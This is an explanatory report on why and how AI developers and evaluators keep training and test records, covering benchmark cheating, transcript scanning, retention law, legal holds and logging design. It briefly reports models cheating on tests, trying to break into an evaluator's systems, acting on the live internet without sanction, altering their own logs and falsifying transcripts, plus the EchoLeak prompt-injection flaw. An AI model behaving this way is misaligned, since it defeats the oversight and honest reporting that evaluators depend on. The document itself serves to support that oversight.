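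For some models, though, the result depends mostly on how testers treat cheating. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with 50% reliability. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A file that held only the 11.3-hour figure and the conclusion would give readers the wrong idea of how METR reached that conclusion.

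### A worked correction

Suppose a developer tests a model with 200 attempts and reports 24 successes, or 12%. A reviewer reads the transcripts and finds that environment errors ended 30 attempts, which the scorer counted as failures, and that the model looked up the answer in 10 of the successes. The reviewer drops the 30 attempts because they are not evidence about the model's ability, and counts the 10 as failures. That leaves 14 successes in 170 attempts, or 8.2%.

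Another reviewer might treat the look-ups differently. Discarding them gives 14 of 160, or 8.8%. If the rules allowed looking things up, counting the look-ups as correct gives 24 of 170, or 14.1%, which is higher than the published score.

Anyone who drops the crashed attempts also assumes they were typical. Long attempts have more time to crash and are often the difficult ones. The model's success rate would be 7% (14 of 200) if it had failed all 30 crashed attempts, and 22% if it had solved them all. To narrow that range, someone has to rerun the 30 attempts with the same model and a repaired copy of the environment.

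A bigger test would shrink the margin of error due to chance but not the distortion from the crashes and look-ups. With 200 attempts, that margin is about 4.5 points either side of 12%, slightly more than the 3.8-point correction. With 20,000, it would be under half a point.

If the developer kept only the score, none of these corrections is possible. A results file with error codes might show the 30 crashes, but it would list the 10 look-ups as ordinary successes.

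### How analysts get through the transcripts

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites tests that use 100 million to a billion tokens per task. At four bytes a token, the text for each task takes at most 4 GB, which is cheap to store but far too much for a person to read. Analysts therefore use scanners, which are programs or language models that search every transcript for a particular pattern.

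Dubois and colleagues set out seven steps for this work and illustrate them with their hacking tests:

1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether anything had made the scores invalid.
2. Prepare a database. They put the transcripts into one format and removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247.
3. Explore the logs. Reading a sample of low-scoring attempts, they saw agents refuse steps as too dangerous or give up halfway.
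4. Refine the question. They narrowed it to how often agents refused, and listed the signs of a refusal.
5. Develop a scanner. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so they had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories.
6. Validate the scanner. They compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 samples, and 99.0% matched.
7. Use the results. A team can rerun the affected attempts, or test statistically whether some tasks provoke more refusals.

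The clean-up in the second step is reasonable for a working copy, but the original archive should keep the incomplete runs, which made up 30 of the 200 attempts in the worked example. The 99.0% figure is a favourable case, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and one researcher supplied the labels. When Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 look for faulty airline tasks, it flagged 35, and only about two-thirds of those matched their own list.

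CAISI found that its system for scanning transcripts spotted unintended shortcuts more reliably when it also had the intended solutions. A company that deletes the solutions after a test therefore makes its transcripts harder to interpret.

Analysts need more transcripts to detect rarer flaws. Mohl and colleagues calculated that human readers can rule out a flaw that affects at least 5% of transcripts if they read about 75 and find no cases. The calculation assumes that a reader notices 80% of cases, so at a 5% rate each transcript has a 4% chance of exposing the flaw. The chance that 75 in a row expose nothing is 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%. A scanner that catches half the cases would need about 120 transcripts.

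As with training rollouts, a sample is likely to miss rare events. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs of its cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later reported that the review had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

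### Attacks that failed

In red-teaming, people try to make a model produce harmful material or to get around its safeguards. Their reports tend to describe the attacks that worked. Three successes in 10 attempts would be much more alarming than three in 10,000, but a reader can't tell which happened if the testers kept only the successes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance for an international network of evaluators, excludes red-teaming from its scope.

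Failed attacks are also evidence. If 300 attacks all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that the success rate for attacks of that kind is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 straight failures only about 5% of the time. The figure is only a rough guide because it depends on the attacks being independent samples of what real attackers would try, and in practice people learn from each failure and change their approach.

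Developers can also reuse failed attacks. An attack that got half an answer before the model refused is an obvious candidate to repeat after any change to the model or its filters. If it then works, the old transcript shows that the change weakened a safeguard.

The transcript of a human attack leaves out much of what a later reader would want to know, so a short note for each session could record the attacker's expertise, the hours spent, what they knew about the safeguards, the ideas they dropped and why they stopped. The hours matter especially when testers report finding nothing, because a determined attacker could spend months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, reports that the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks.

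Records of models' own failed attempts are also worth keeping. During one UK AISI test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into the institute's testing systems by running code on an outside service. It did not succeed, and a pass-or-fail score would have recorded only that it had not solved the task.

### When an outside evaluator holds the transcripts

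Independent testing often splits the record between the developer and the evaluator. Under zero data retention, a model provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's outside evaluators work with this setting, and that OpenAI offers it on request where technically feasible. Google DeepMind and xAI say they neither log nor retain evaluators' inputs and outputs. Anthropic's outside testers gave it summaries of their initial findings, so a developer may have a summary while the evaluator has the transcripts.

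Evaluators have good reasons to keep developers from reading or storing their test material. Writing a hard test can take months, and the test loses much of its value if the questions reach the developer's training data, even by accident. A developer that could read the prompts might also fix only the behaviours the evaluator was checking. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree not to store or analyse material from an outside evaluator's test runs without that evaluator's express permission.

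A developer that lacks the transcripts of a test will find it harder to investigate an incident later, because it has to rely on someone else's reading of events. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from a hacking test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after staff noticed the transfers. OpenAI learned of a separate incident from Irregular, a security-testing company, and based its account of the damage on Irregular's investigation. Anthropic could search for incidents itself because it had kept the transcripts, including those of runs in Irregular's test environment.

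Summaries are a poor substitute for full transcripts. Mohl and colleagues describe an automated auditor called BenchGuard that found 91.7% of the known flaws in one benchmark when it had full transcripts, and 83.3% without them. On a second benchmark, only summaries were available, and they did not help consistently. This evidence is limited because the first result comes from a single model.

UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating. If an evaluator cannot see a model's reasoning and the developer deletes it under zero data retention, later investigators cannot recover it.

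A contract could deal with much of this without exposing the evaluator's questions. The evaluator would keep the full transcripts for an agreed period, and for longer if either side reported an incident. It would give the developer a list of runs with the time, the model version and a hash of each transcript, so either party could later detect changes to the transcripts. The developer would keep the matching checkpoint and filter settings, and could also encrypt and store any hidden reasoning, with a key that works only if both parties agree to open the file.

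The contract should also set a deadline for reporting incidents, name who may hand transcripts to a regulator, and say what happens if the evaluator closes down. After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would establish clearer processes for notification and escalation. Google DeepMind already receives prompts and replies from outside evaluators where both sides agree, and its own experts then rate how severe the harm is.

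### Who should be able to read them

Kirgis and colleagues want developers and benchmark makers to release transcripts routinely. They argue that redaction and gated access, which lets approved reviewers read the files under set conditions, can address likely objections about test contamination, trade secrets and privacy. The paper gives few details on how this would work, and the argument seems more convincing for some kinds of material than for others.

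Releasing transcripts risks contaminating the tests. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found a benchmark's dataset online during a test and copied the answers. HAL encrypts its transcripts, which should keep them out of careless web scraping, but it also publishes the decryption script, so anyone determined could still read them. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request. A developer could also release the transcripts only after retiring the test.

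Trade secrets are harder to redact, because a model's raw reasoning may itself show how the company trains it. Gated access can work instead. For example, OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and reviewed METR's evaluation before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also points out that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

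Redacting hazardous content can make a test score impossible to check. If a test measures whether a model gives correct help with a pathogen, for example, a reviewer needs to read that help. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours transparency by default. But according to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute would withhold details of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tests, and of methods for getting past safeguards. Reviewers with the right clearance could still read the unredacted transcripts in a secure setting.

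Restricting access can also keep out people who could find errors. Liu, at Shandong University, found HAL's errors in a few days using public files, and the maintainers confirmed them within five weeks. A system open only to approved evaluators might well have excluded Liu. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing the less sensitive parts of the record, including software versions, exclusions and the share of attempts that the scorer graded. All of these objections concern who may read a transcript, and a developer or evaluator can address them without deleting it.

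## What the law makes developers keep and when deletion must stop

Some laws require AI developers to keep certain documents for a fixed number of years, even if nothing has gone wrong. Anyone who expects a lawsuit must also stop deleting material that might be evidence in it. The laws written for frontier AI mostly protect documentation. Preservation of raw logs depends much more on the older rules about lawsuits, which usually take effect only once a dispute is foreseeable.

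### Ten years of documents in the EU

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. They must keep this up to date and give it to regulators on request. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and the computing power used. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk".

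Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must conduct and document adversarial testing, and must track, document and report serious incidents.

Neither article sets a retention period, but there is one in the *Code of Practice* (2025) of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply. Under Measure 1.1, a company that signs the code completes model documentation before release, updates it when something relevant changes, and keeps the earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market. An investigator can use the old versions to see what the company wrote at launch, before anyone complained. Measure 1.3 requires the company to protect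 the documents from "unintended alterations", which is a weaker requirement than keeping a tamper-evident log.

Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations, evaluation results and safety mitigations of models with systemic risk. They must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after release. Companies must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and their reasons for choosing one method over another. They don't have to hold this information in one place and can compile it when the AI Office asks. That saves work, but the reasons for a release decision might remain in several people's mailboxes for years. The code sets a separate minimum of five years for serious incidents.

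A company could meet these documentation duties without keeping any transcripts. In the earlier example, where the model succeeded in 24 of 200 attempts, the documentation could look complete if it described the method and gave the 12% score, even if it left out that the model had looked up 10 of the answers. The AI Office can request additional information it needs for its work, so it could ask for the transcripts, but these measures do not require the company to have kept them.

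The ten-year retention period starts when a model goes on the market. It therefore never starts for a research model that stays inside the company, even though that model's training records may explain why a later model behaves as it does.

The Act includes a duty to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the duty applies, it will cover logs of the finished system in use, not the training runs or safety tests of the model inside it.

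Companies that don't sign the code still have to comply with the two articles. When the code came out in 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 10.1 but not Measure 1.1. The code also states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly governs what developers must publish. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

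That is the law's only explicit retention period for these documents, and it does not cover the test data behind them. SB 53 does give developers an indirect reason to keep more, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that publishes a reassuring test result and deletes the transcripts may find it hard to defend the statement two years later, though the state would also have trouble disproving it.

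New York came close to a much stronger rule. The version of its RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to record the specific tests they used to assess a frontier model, and the results, in enough detail for a third party to replicate the testing procedure. Developers had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. They had to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions, for the same period.

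The December text would have protected most of an agent test's minimum record, such as the tasks and the scorer, because nobody can repeat the test without those parts. It was less clear whether the text covered transcripts. Someone can repeat a procedure without seeing the original attempts, and a developer might have argued that the score was the "result". Without the transcripts, an outsider who reran the test and got a different score might be unable to tell whether the first one was wrong.

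On 27 March 2026 Hochul signed an amendment that replaces most of this with provisions modelled on California's, effective 1 January 2027. It removes the duty to keep replicable test records. The remaining record duty appears to be California's, which requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

| Law | What the developer keeps | For how long | Does it reach raw logs? |
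|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 53, with Measure 1.1 | Model documentation, including earlier versions | Until 10 years after release | No |
| EU Article 55, with Measure 10.1 | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least 10 years after release | No |
| EU code, serious incidents | Relevant information gathered about the incident | At least 5 years | Only logs that the company gathered for the incident |
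| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of redacted public documents | 5 years | No |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 text | Test details and results that would allow replication, and the full safety protocol | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years | Partly |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Unredacted versions of redacted public documents | 5 years | No |

The New York change matters because a developer whose documents are in order can delete most of its rollouts and test transcripts without breaking any of the other laws in the table, as long as nobody is suing or investigating it.

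### When a legal hold begins

In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party knows, or reasonably should know, that litigation is foreseeable. This can happen before anyone files a lawsuit. Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, lists a claim letter, a demand and, in some contexts, a cease-and-desist letter as possible triggers. Once the duty begins, it covers all potentially relevant information, however the company's retention schedule classifies it.

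For an AI developer, the difficult cases arise before it receives any letter about a claim. A red-team report that a model gives dangerous answers is probably not enough by itself to require the developer to stop deleting records, because developers get such reports all the time and most lead to repairs rather than lawsuits. An incident with an identifiable victim gives a developer more reason to expect a lawsuit. When models under test took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in July 2026, the developers and evaluators involved had an obvious reason to expect a claim from anyone whose systems the models had affected.

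Timing matters most where software deletes records automatically. Suppose a company deletes certain logs after 30 days and receives a claim letter today. It has only the last 30 days of those logs. If its lawyers and engineers take two weeks to stop the deletion, it will also lose the oldest 14 days of these.

The duty to preserve also applies to records that someone else stores. Federal rules cover material in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and control can include a legal right or a practical ability to obtain the material. If a developer's contract lets it demand an outside evaluator's transcripts after an incident, the developer may well have control of them for this purpose and should then ask the evaluator to keep them. Without such a right, the case for control is weaker, though a court can still order the evaluator to hand over its own copies.

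A standing duty to keep records and a legal hold don't necessarily cover the same records. According to the official committee note to the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a separate legal requirement to keep something does not automatically create a duty to keep it for a particular lawsuit. A company could therefore break a ten-year documentation rule without being sanctioned in an unrelated case. It could also comply fully with that rule and still destroy evidence it had to keep for a lawsuit.

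### "Reasonable steps" and the two levels of sanction

That rule is Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A court applies it in steps:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or replace it from another source?
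4. If so, did the loss harm the other side, or did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information?

If the loss caused harm, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". It might let the other side tell the jury about the missing records, or stop the party that lost them from using related evidence. The court must find intent, not just serious carelessness, before it can impose harsher sanctions. It may then tell jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against that party without a trial.

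"Reasonable steps" do not have to be perfect. According to the committee note, courts should consider how sophisticated the party is and whether the effort and cost were proportionate to the case. The routine, good-faith operation of a computer system is also relevant under the note, so a company that loses a few files in a storage failure may still have taken reasonable steps. A developer with thousands of engineers would find it much harder to explain why nobody turned off a deletion script. Subject to Inquiry observes that courts have not yet decided what counts as reasonable for AI records.

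Suppose a developer's deletion schedule erases the transcripts of a safety test a month after a claim letter. If an outside evaluator has a complete copy, the developer can replace them and Rule 37(e) does not apply. If there is no copy, repeating the test would not recover the original transcripts, and the court would consider whether the loss harmed the other party and whether the developer intended to deprive that party of the evidence. A manager's email saying to let the schedule run because the transcripts looked bad would probably matter more than anything in the technical logs.

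Rule 37(e) covers only electronic information in civil cases. Under a federal criminal statute, anyone who knowingly destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not begun.

### The order to keep every ChatGPT log

The best-known test of these rules for an AI company is a group of copyright cases against OpenAI in New York. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, counts 16 combined lawsuits, from plaintiffs including the New York Times, the Chicago Tribune and many authors. They allege that OpenAI trained its models on their work without permission. Most of the disputed logs were conversations between ChatGPT and its users, and few if any came from training runs or safety tests.

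The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. OpenAI continued to delete some conversations, either at users' request or under its default policy. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of pre-trial disputes, ordered OpenAI to preserve and store separately "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including conversations that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require the company to erase.

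OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' choices and conflicted with privacy laws around the world. Wang had noted that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the court was also concerned about bias in the remaining logs. If people who delete their conversations use ChatGPT differently from people who keep them, no sample of the surviving logs can correct for the difference. Wang thought it too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI against the value of the evidence. A few days later she refused to reconsider the order, but left OpenAI free to ask again.

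The order lasted about four and a half months. On 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts that the parties listed by internet domain.

Maatman and colleagues conclude that courts will tell companies to preserve data broadly at first and let them negotiate later, and that setting data aside is safer than destroying it. That seems a fair reading of this case, but it is one magistrate judge's approach, and other judges need not follow it. The order came more than 16 months after the first of the newspapers' lawsuits, too late to preserve anything OpenAI had already permanently deleted.

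### From 20 million conversations to a sanctions motion

Preserving records doesn't mean that the other side gets to see them. The news organisations first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI had kept, then accepted its offer of 20 million. (Lee gives this as 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, but 20 million out of tens of billions would be 0.2% at most.) In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the matching conversations.

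Wang rejected this in November. OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original works, so conversations containing none of the plaintiffs' text could still be relevant. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Stein found Wang had sufficiently considered users' privacy. The safeguards were the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who may use the material.

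In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. These older logs are valuable because nobody can recreate them by questioning the current product. The same order covered parts of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, which automatic logging would not have captured.

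On 9 July 2026, in a memorandum supporting a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets. Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* that they also accused it of destroying millions of chat histories. They based much of this on an OpenAI expert's April testimony, but the public version of the motion blacks out what the expert admitted. They asked for money, special jury instructions and other measures. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false".

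In its formal reply in August, OpenAI argued that it had not violated a preservation order or misrepresented what it could search. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, adds that one possible sanction would stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations as evidence. That would resemble the milder measures under Rule 37(e). An instruction to presume that the lost chats were unfavourable to OpenAI would require a finding that it meant to deprive the plaintiffs of them. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026, so for now the motion shows what the plaintiffs allege but does not establish what OpenAI did.

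### Deleted training data

A separate dispute in the same litigation is more directly about training records. It concerns two datasets of books, Books1 and Books2, that OpenAI deleted in 2022. Briefly's *NYC judge* says that the datasets were thought to contain more than 100,000 books and that OpenAI deleted them a year before any litigation. OpenAI says they are the only training datasets it has ever deleted.

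The plaintiffs would have trouble treating the deletion itself as a breach of the duty to preserve, because they would first have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen a lawsuit in 2022. They wanted to know the reason for the deletion, since evidence that the company knew it was infringing copyright could greatly increase the damages.

OpenAI first said that it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them. It later withdrew that explanation and claimed that its reasons were protected as confidential legal advice. In November 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived this protection, but did not accept the plaintiffs' further argument that an exception for crime or fraud applied (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again*, 2025). At a hearing in January 2026, Stein said that OpenAI's changes of position were "not a good look", but that its messages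 with lawyers might be protected after all (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge*, 2026).

OpenAI still had other staff messages after the data was deleted, and the dispute over them was about whether it could keep them confidential. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages and emails about its training process and the deletion of books that came from Library Genesis, a pirate library. Wang found that most of the messages did not qualify as legal advice.

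Keeping the books would also have been risky. In a case against Anthropic, another federal judge, William Alsup, criticised the company for storing books permanently in a general library instead of deleting them after training. A developer may therefore have a good legal reason to delete a dataset that later turns out to be evidence. The developer could reduce the problem by keeping a list of the titles, their sources and a hash of each file, along with a dated note of who approved the deletion and why. Such a note would have helped OpenAI if its first explanation was true.

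### What carries over to training and test records

The orders about ChatGPT logs make some arguments for deleting rollouts and test transcripts much weaker once a developer can expect a lawsuit. Federal rules make no exception for text that a machine wrote, and OpenAI could not justify deleting logs just by saying that its software always deletes them after 30 days. The orders do not establish that developers must keep every rollout or test transcript.

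A record's relevance would depend on the claim. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) advises that the other side typically cannot demand system-wide logs and training data unless these records bear directly on the claims and are within the company's control. That excludes a great deal of material for most businesses that use a chatbot. But when a developer is sued over how its model behaves, its training and test records may be the most direct evidence available.

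Wang's reasoning about the 20 million conversations could also apply to safety tests. If a developer argued in court that a model's dangerous answers were rare, the plaintiff would need the harmless transcripts as well as the dangerous ones to check the rate. If the developer had kept only the transcripts its monitors flagged, it could not prove that claim.

If one conversation in a million reproduced a newspaper article, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But a sample of conversations, like a sample of training rollouts, would probably miss an event that happened only once, such as a test run in which an agent broke into a stranger's server. After an incident, the hold therefore has to specify the runs involved and the model version, settings and scorer used.

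Privacy should be less of an obstacle for much of this material, since many rollouts and test transcripts involve invented tasks and no real users. Storage cost is a bigger obstacle. In the illustrative training run, the hourly checkpoints took up hundreds of times as much space as the text of all the rollouts combined. A court weighing proportionality might well expect a developer to keep the text but only a selection of the checkpoints.

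In September 2025 the same court refused to make the New York Times hand over prompts and outputs from an AI tool that the newspaper used internally. It found that they were irrelevant to the main copyright questions and that reviewing tens of thousands of entries would be disproportionate. The law firm Arnold & Porter reads the ruling as confirming that preservation should be targeted. But the ruling was about handing material over, and the firm notes that preservation is a separate duty. A company that expects to win an argument about relevance still has to keep the records until a judge decides.

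Developers can prepare for this before anyone threatens to sue. Maatman and colleagues recommend building systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. The equivalent for training and test records would be pausing deletion for a particular training run, model version or evaluation. A company that can't do this may have to either stop all deletion, at great expense, or lose some evidence while engineers work out which files matter.

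### The Justice Department's memorandum

On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memorandum on how to judge companies' controls over AI. The Department of Justice (2026) describes it as guidance for evaluating companies that "develop, deploy, or use" the technology, so it applies to a bank with a customer-service agent as well as to OpenAI. The memorandum calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order of September 2026. Robinson (2026) points out in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the underlying definition is broad enough to include many ordinary business tools.

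Under one of its six principles, prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI did and what people did around it, including their instructions and choices and any warnings. The suggested questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. This is similar to the reconstruction test that researchers have proposed, but prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

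*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memorandum's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular recordkeeping procedure. Having poor records is not in itself an offence. But prosecutors already consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and on what terms to settle, and the memorandum sets out what they should look for. They may give credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent the misconduct, but a company that can't reconstruct events will find it harder to earn that credit.

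This partly offsets an incentive in the rules on lawsuits to keep few records. Rule 37(e) applies only to information that a party should have preserved for litigation, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to keep very little and delete it quickly while there are no complaints. Under the memorandum, a prosecutor can ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks. It gives the example of zero data retention, where prosecutors should ask whether the arrangement made sense for the use in question and whether the company kept other evidence.

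Many outside safety tests run under zero data retention. A developer could defend that choice fairly easily if the evaluator had agreed to keep the full transcripts and produce them after an incident, but would have a harder time if neither side had kept them.

Nobody yet knows how much weight prosecutors will give to any of this. As of 5 December, the memorandum was two days old, and the task force behind it, which the department announced only in November, may revise it.

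## How central logging works and what it misses

Suppose an AI agent taking a safety test on a developer's network runs a command that copies a file to an outside website while nobody is watching. Six months later, an investigator who wants to know what happened will have to rely on the developer's logging pipeline, the series of programs that record events, send the records to a central store and keep them there until they expire.

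### Capturing the action

A developer can record the copying in three places. A logger at the model interface, the software that passes text to and from the model, records the prompt, the model's reasoning and its request to run a command. A logger at the tool layer, which carries out such requests, records the command that ran and its result. A logger on the network records the connection to the website and how much data left.

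The record of a model's tool requests may not match what the system did. A filter might change a command before it runs, or the command might start a program that opens connections not mentioned in the request. The network record would show the extra traffic, but only its destination and volume if it is encrypted. A connection with no matching tool request is a good reason to investigate.

Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the code that assembles prompts. One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal private data. They could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as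 the system received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that deliberately leaves out the agent's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to record it. The system records the action the agent proposed, the safety rules applied to it, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the information the agent used, the software versions running, and who delegated the task. A developer logging its own models does not face that contractual restriction, and the cases of accidental grading show how useful saved reasoning can be.

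### One run, one clock

An investigator can join the three records of the copied file only if they share an identifier. The scheduler that starts the run should assign this identifier, and every component should attach it automatically. *Agentic process evidence* proposes a format in which each session has an identifier and can include a reference to the session that started it. Each tool request also shares an identifier with its result, so a reader can match them even when many requests overlap.

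Clock differences can also make events appear in the wrong order. If the network logger's clock runs three seconds slow, the log may show the file leaving before the agent asked to send it. Developers synchronise their machines, but small differences remain, so it helps to number the events as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues pass all events through a single program that numbers them in order. The program can also mark events that ran at the same time, because the order in which events reach the recorder may not show which caused which.

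### Moving the record out of reach

The logger should send each entry to the store immediately, through an account that can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Until the entry arrives, the only copy is on a machine that the agent may be able to reach. OpenAI reported that models in its 2026 tests sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs, but that these attempts did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and Redwood Research found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the two organizations evaluated, always on a small scale. An investigator can compare records from several capture points to check whether they agree.

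If the connection to the store fails, the logger can hold entries in a local queue and send them later. Because entries are numbered, the store can detect that entry 1,043 has arrived without 1,042. The developer has to decide in advance whether the agent may keep running while logging is down. Stopping seems sensible during a test of dangerous capabilities, since losing an hour does little harm. The developer would probably keep a product with millions of users running and mark the gap in the log.

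### Finding, reading and deleting the record

An index lets staff find the entry once it is in the store. *Agentic process evidence* describes three kinds of search that a store should support. Staff should be able to start from an outcome, such as a change to some code, and find the signed summary of the work behind it. From the summary, they should be able to retrieve every session log it cites. They should also be able to list every session that used a particular tool or model, which they would need if they learned that an attacker had compromised that tool.

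The store needs limits on reading as well as writing, since logs may contain private data, passwords or dangerous instructions. It should also record who reads what. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor looking into three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the others from them. But someone who obtained the key for a whole batch, for instance through a subpoena, could read everything in it.

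When an entry arrives, the store gives it an expiry date based on the type of record. Before deleting an entry, the software checks whether a legal hold covers its run, model version or date. A hold can be this specific only if entries carry those labels. The store should log each deletion and can keep the hash (a short fingerprint) of what it deleted. If an outside evaluator later produces a copy, staff can use the hash to check whether it matches the original.

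### Who should control the store

A research team should not be able to delete the central records of its own runs. Researchers may want to hide a bad result before a release, though records are probably deleted more often by someone clearing disk space at the end of a project. An AI agent working with a researcher's credentials can also delete anything the researcher can.

The security team is an obvious owner because it usually runs similar systems already. But it may also have mistakes to hide, such as an alert that it dismissed too quickly. It is therefore safer to divide the powers, for example like this:

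| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Research team | Read and annotate its own runs; delete its working copies | Change or delete anything in the central store |
| Security team | Operate the store and run scheduled deletions | Shorten a retention period or lift a hold |
| Legal team | Place and lift holds | Delete records |
| Internal audit | Read the records and the history of access and deletion | Operate the store |

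Early deletion, for instance of private data that the store collected by mistake, would need approval from both security and legal.

Gomez and colleagues describe how internal audit could work at a frontier AI company. The auditors would be separate from the product and safety teams and report to the board, and staff who had recently helped to design a control could not audit it. Auditors with technical access could verify that logging is complete and that access controls work. They should test the system in operation, because good written procedures are little evidence that it works. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented incident-handling procedures but left known flaws unpatched before its 2017 breach.

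This division protects the records from any one team, but the company as a whole still controls them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* makes the same point about append-only logs, which accept new entries but don't allow changes to existing ones. If the organisation runs the log within its own systems, outsiders may be able to detect some tampering but still have to trust the organisation.

### Hash chains

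Tamper-evident logs commonly use a hash chain. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

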